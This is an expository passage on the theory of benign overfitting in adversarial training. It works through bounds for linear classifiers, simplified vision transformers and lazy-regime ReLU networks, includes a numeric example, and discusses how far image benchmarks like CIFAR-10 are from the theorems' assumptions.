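A classifier can fit every wrong label in its training set and still be nearly optimal on new data, which is called benign overfitting. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that this can happen under attack. Their inputs are x = yμ + noise, where the noise coordinates are independent with mean zero and bounded tails, and a small fraction ν of the labels may then be wrong. The theorem requires, up to constants:

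- a dimension d of at least n‖μ‖² and at least n² log(n/δ)
- a signal with ‖μ‖² at least log(n/δ) and at least ε‖μ‖, or ε‖μ‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack
- a radius ε below both a constant and the largest margin on the training set.

As T grows, the robust error under a Euclidean attack is then at most

ν + exp(−c [(‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖)/((c′ + ε)√d) − ε]²)

where c and c′ are constants. For an ℓ∞ attack, 4ε‖μ‖ becomes 4ε‖μ‖₁ and the last ε becomes ε√d. After a finite number of steps, the bracket also loses a term of order ‖μ‖ log n/log T.

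This bound is not a power of n, and in the limit n appears only in the bound's conditions. A direct calculation suggests that the true error still decreases as n grows.

In this example, n = 100, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖ = 20, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, and ten training labels are wrong. Li and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a Euclidean attack approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which we can solve for by hand here because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. All 100 training examples, including the ten with wrong labels, lie about 35 from the boundary, on the side that matches their labels. A new input lies on the side of its true class, at a distance of about 8 with standard deviation 1. The table assumes that 10% of the test labels are also wrong.

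| ε | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust test error of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 98% | 10% |

At ε = 1 the robust generalisation gap is 10 points, but the excess robust risk is practically zero. Any valid bound on the gap must be at least 0.1, so it cannot be used to show that the excess risk is this small. At ε = 8 the training error is still zero, but the overfitting is no longer benign.

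The distance for new inputs is roughly (1 − 2ν)√n ‖μ‖²/√d when noise dominates the weights. So for small ε, the error beyond ν falls exponentially in n while the conditions hold. The published exponent contains ‖μ‖⁴/d without the factor n, so it is probably loose.

The wrong labels are harmless because the dimension is high. Two inputs in this example are about 450 apart, so a new input is almost never near a mislabelled one. Each wrong label changes the classifier mainly along its own noise vector, which is nearly perpendicular to everything else. An ℓ∞ attack does much more damage in the same example because ‖w‖₁ is about 250 times the Euclidean length of the weights, so an attack with ε = 0.03 cancels the distance of 8.

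In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% label noise, Chen and colleagues varied the signal strength ‖μ‖. Training error was always zero. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 or d^0.4, the robust error fell towards 10% as d grew. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, it fell at first and then rose. These results fit the theorem, in which the exponent grows with d only if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4).

### Networks under similar assumptions

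Two analyses from 2024 extend this approach to neural networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora assume robust realisability, meaning that some model is right on the data even under attack, and Wang, Zhang and Arora assume that the data are linearly separable apart from label noise. Both analyses also restrict the size of the attack.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In the paper's data model, one patch contains one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length ‖μ‖, and the label determines which. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The adversary can move every patch by up to ε.

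If ε is small relative to ‖μ‖, by a logarithmic factor, the attention learns to pick out the signal. At larger ε the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise, so the attention weights stay almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still learn, but it needs more steps and more data. With S = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) as the signal-to-noise ratio, nS² must be at least a constant in the first case and at least of order 1/τ in the second, where τ is the target training loss. In both cases the robust test error is at most

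exp(−C (‖μ‖²/σ²) (1 − ε/‖μ‖)²)

Again, n appears in the theorem's conditions but not in its bound. The theorem allows ε up to a constant times ‖μ‖. This constant must be below 1/√2 (about 0.71), because at ε = ‖μ‖/√2 the adversary can move both signals to the point halfway between them, and no classifier can then beat random guessing.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, predicts the whole learning curve instead of giving upper bounds. The model depends on the input only through ⟨w, x⟩, the data come from two Gaussian classes, the attack is Euclidean, and each training step uses a new example. As the dimension d grows, with the number of steps proportional to d, the robust risk follows the solution of a system of differential equations. The error of this prediction is at most of order d^(−a) for any a below 1/2, which is a bound on the accuracy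 of the approximation and not a learning rate.

For least squares with noiseless labels, ordinary training with a small enough constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the minimiser, because every example's gradient vanishes there. Under attack, an example that the model predicts almost exactly still has a gradient of size about ε‖w‖‖x‖, and Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress. The equations cannot describe robust overfitting, however, because each example appears only once and there is no training set to overfit.

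### Staying near a random start

General data has no known direction to follow, so Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, combine an analysis of training with uniform convergence. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with early stopping against a perfect attack, and allow noisy labels and general perturbation sets.

Early stopping keeps the weights within some distance D of their random start, so the network stays in the lazy regime. The Rademacher complexity of this small region is proportional to D/√n, plus a width-dependent term for the attack. The proof applies the resulting bound to both the trained network and a reference network with low robust risk, and shows that the trained network does nearly as well as the reference on the sample. This comparison works even when the lowest robust risk is high, a case where proving that training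 error reaches zero would not help. With suitable parameters, the trained network's robust risk comes arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any function can achieve.

That guarantee is for the logistic loss, and a low loss does not always mean a low robust error. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, the label equals the input, and the adversary can swap the two inputs. A constant answer achieves the best robust error, 50%. The function 0.001x has almost the lowest possible robust loss, but the adversary can make it wrong on every example. Li and Telgarsky show that moving the decision threshold fixes this. With the best threshold, the excess robust error is at most about 1.2 times the square root of the excess robust loss. An excess loss of order 1/√n therefore guarantees only an excess error of order n^(−1/4). In the low-loss case this conversion is unnecessary, because every robust error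 has a loss of at least log 2.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values remain vulnerable to a single gradient step on the input, even when theory guarantees that they learn efficiently and generalise well without an attack.

A rough calculation shows why. If inputs have length 1, hidden weights are standard Gaussian and output weights are ±1/√m, the starting network's output is typically about 0.7, and its gradient with respect to the input has length about √(d/2), or 20 for d = 784. Moving the input by about 0.04 is then enough to change the sign of the output. If the network is very wide and its weights move by D, both the output and the length of this gradient change by at most about D. At D = 3, moving the input by 0.22 is still enough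 to change the sign. For the network to resist an attack of fixed size, D has to grow roughly like √d.

The two results can both hold because Li and Telgarsky allow the reference network to be further from the initial weights if the network is wide enough. Their bound then grows in proportion to this distance, D. With D = 20 and n = 10,000, D/√n is 0.2 before multiplying by any constants.

### How far image data are from the assumptions

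Image benchmarks are far from meeting the conditions on dimension. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 and 50,000 training images, but with all constants set to 1, the requirement d ≥ n² log n of Chen and colleagues allows only about 30 images at that dimension. The transformer theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁴/τ⁴, which is 10¹² for 100 images and a target training loss of 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so benign overfitting might also occur in lower dimensions.

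Rice and colleagues found, however, that overfitting under attack is harmful on real images. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang in which linear regression and nearly linear networks that fit noisy labels become steeper and therefore less robust. The effect of fitting noise under attack depends on the strength of the signal, the dimension and ε, as the table above shows even for a single classifier.

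Robust realisability is also doubtful for CIFAR-10, if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that the lowest attainable robust error is near 10%. A network may still correctly classify almost the whole training set under attack, as the early network with 96% robust training accuracy did. The results on separable training data could then describe how such a network continues to train, but not how it performs on new images.

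The data models are most useful for identifying mechanisms. The linear analysis explains why an ℓ∞ attack favours a few strong coordinates, and the transformer analysis predicts that attention stops learning above a certain ε. Experiments can test both claims even if they don't meet the theorems' conditions on dimension. The exponential error bounds are harder to apply to other data, because they depend on noise that is independent of the signal and spread over far more dimensions than there are examples.
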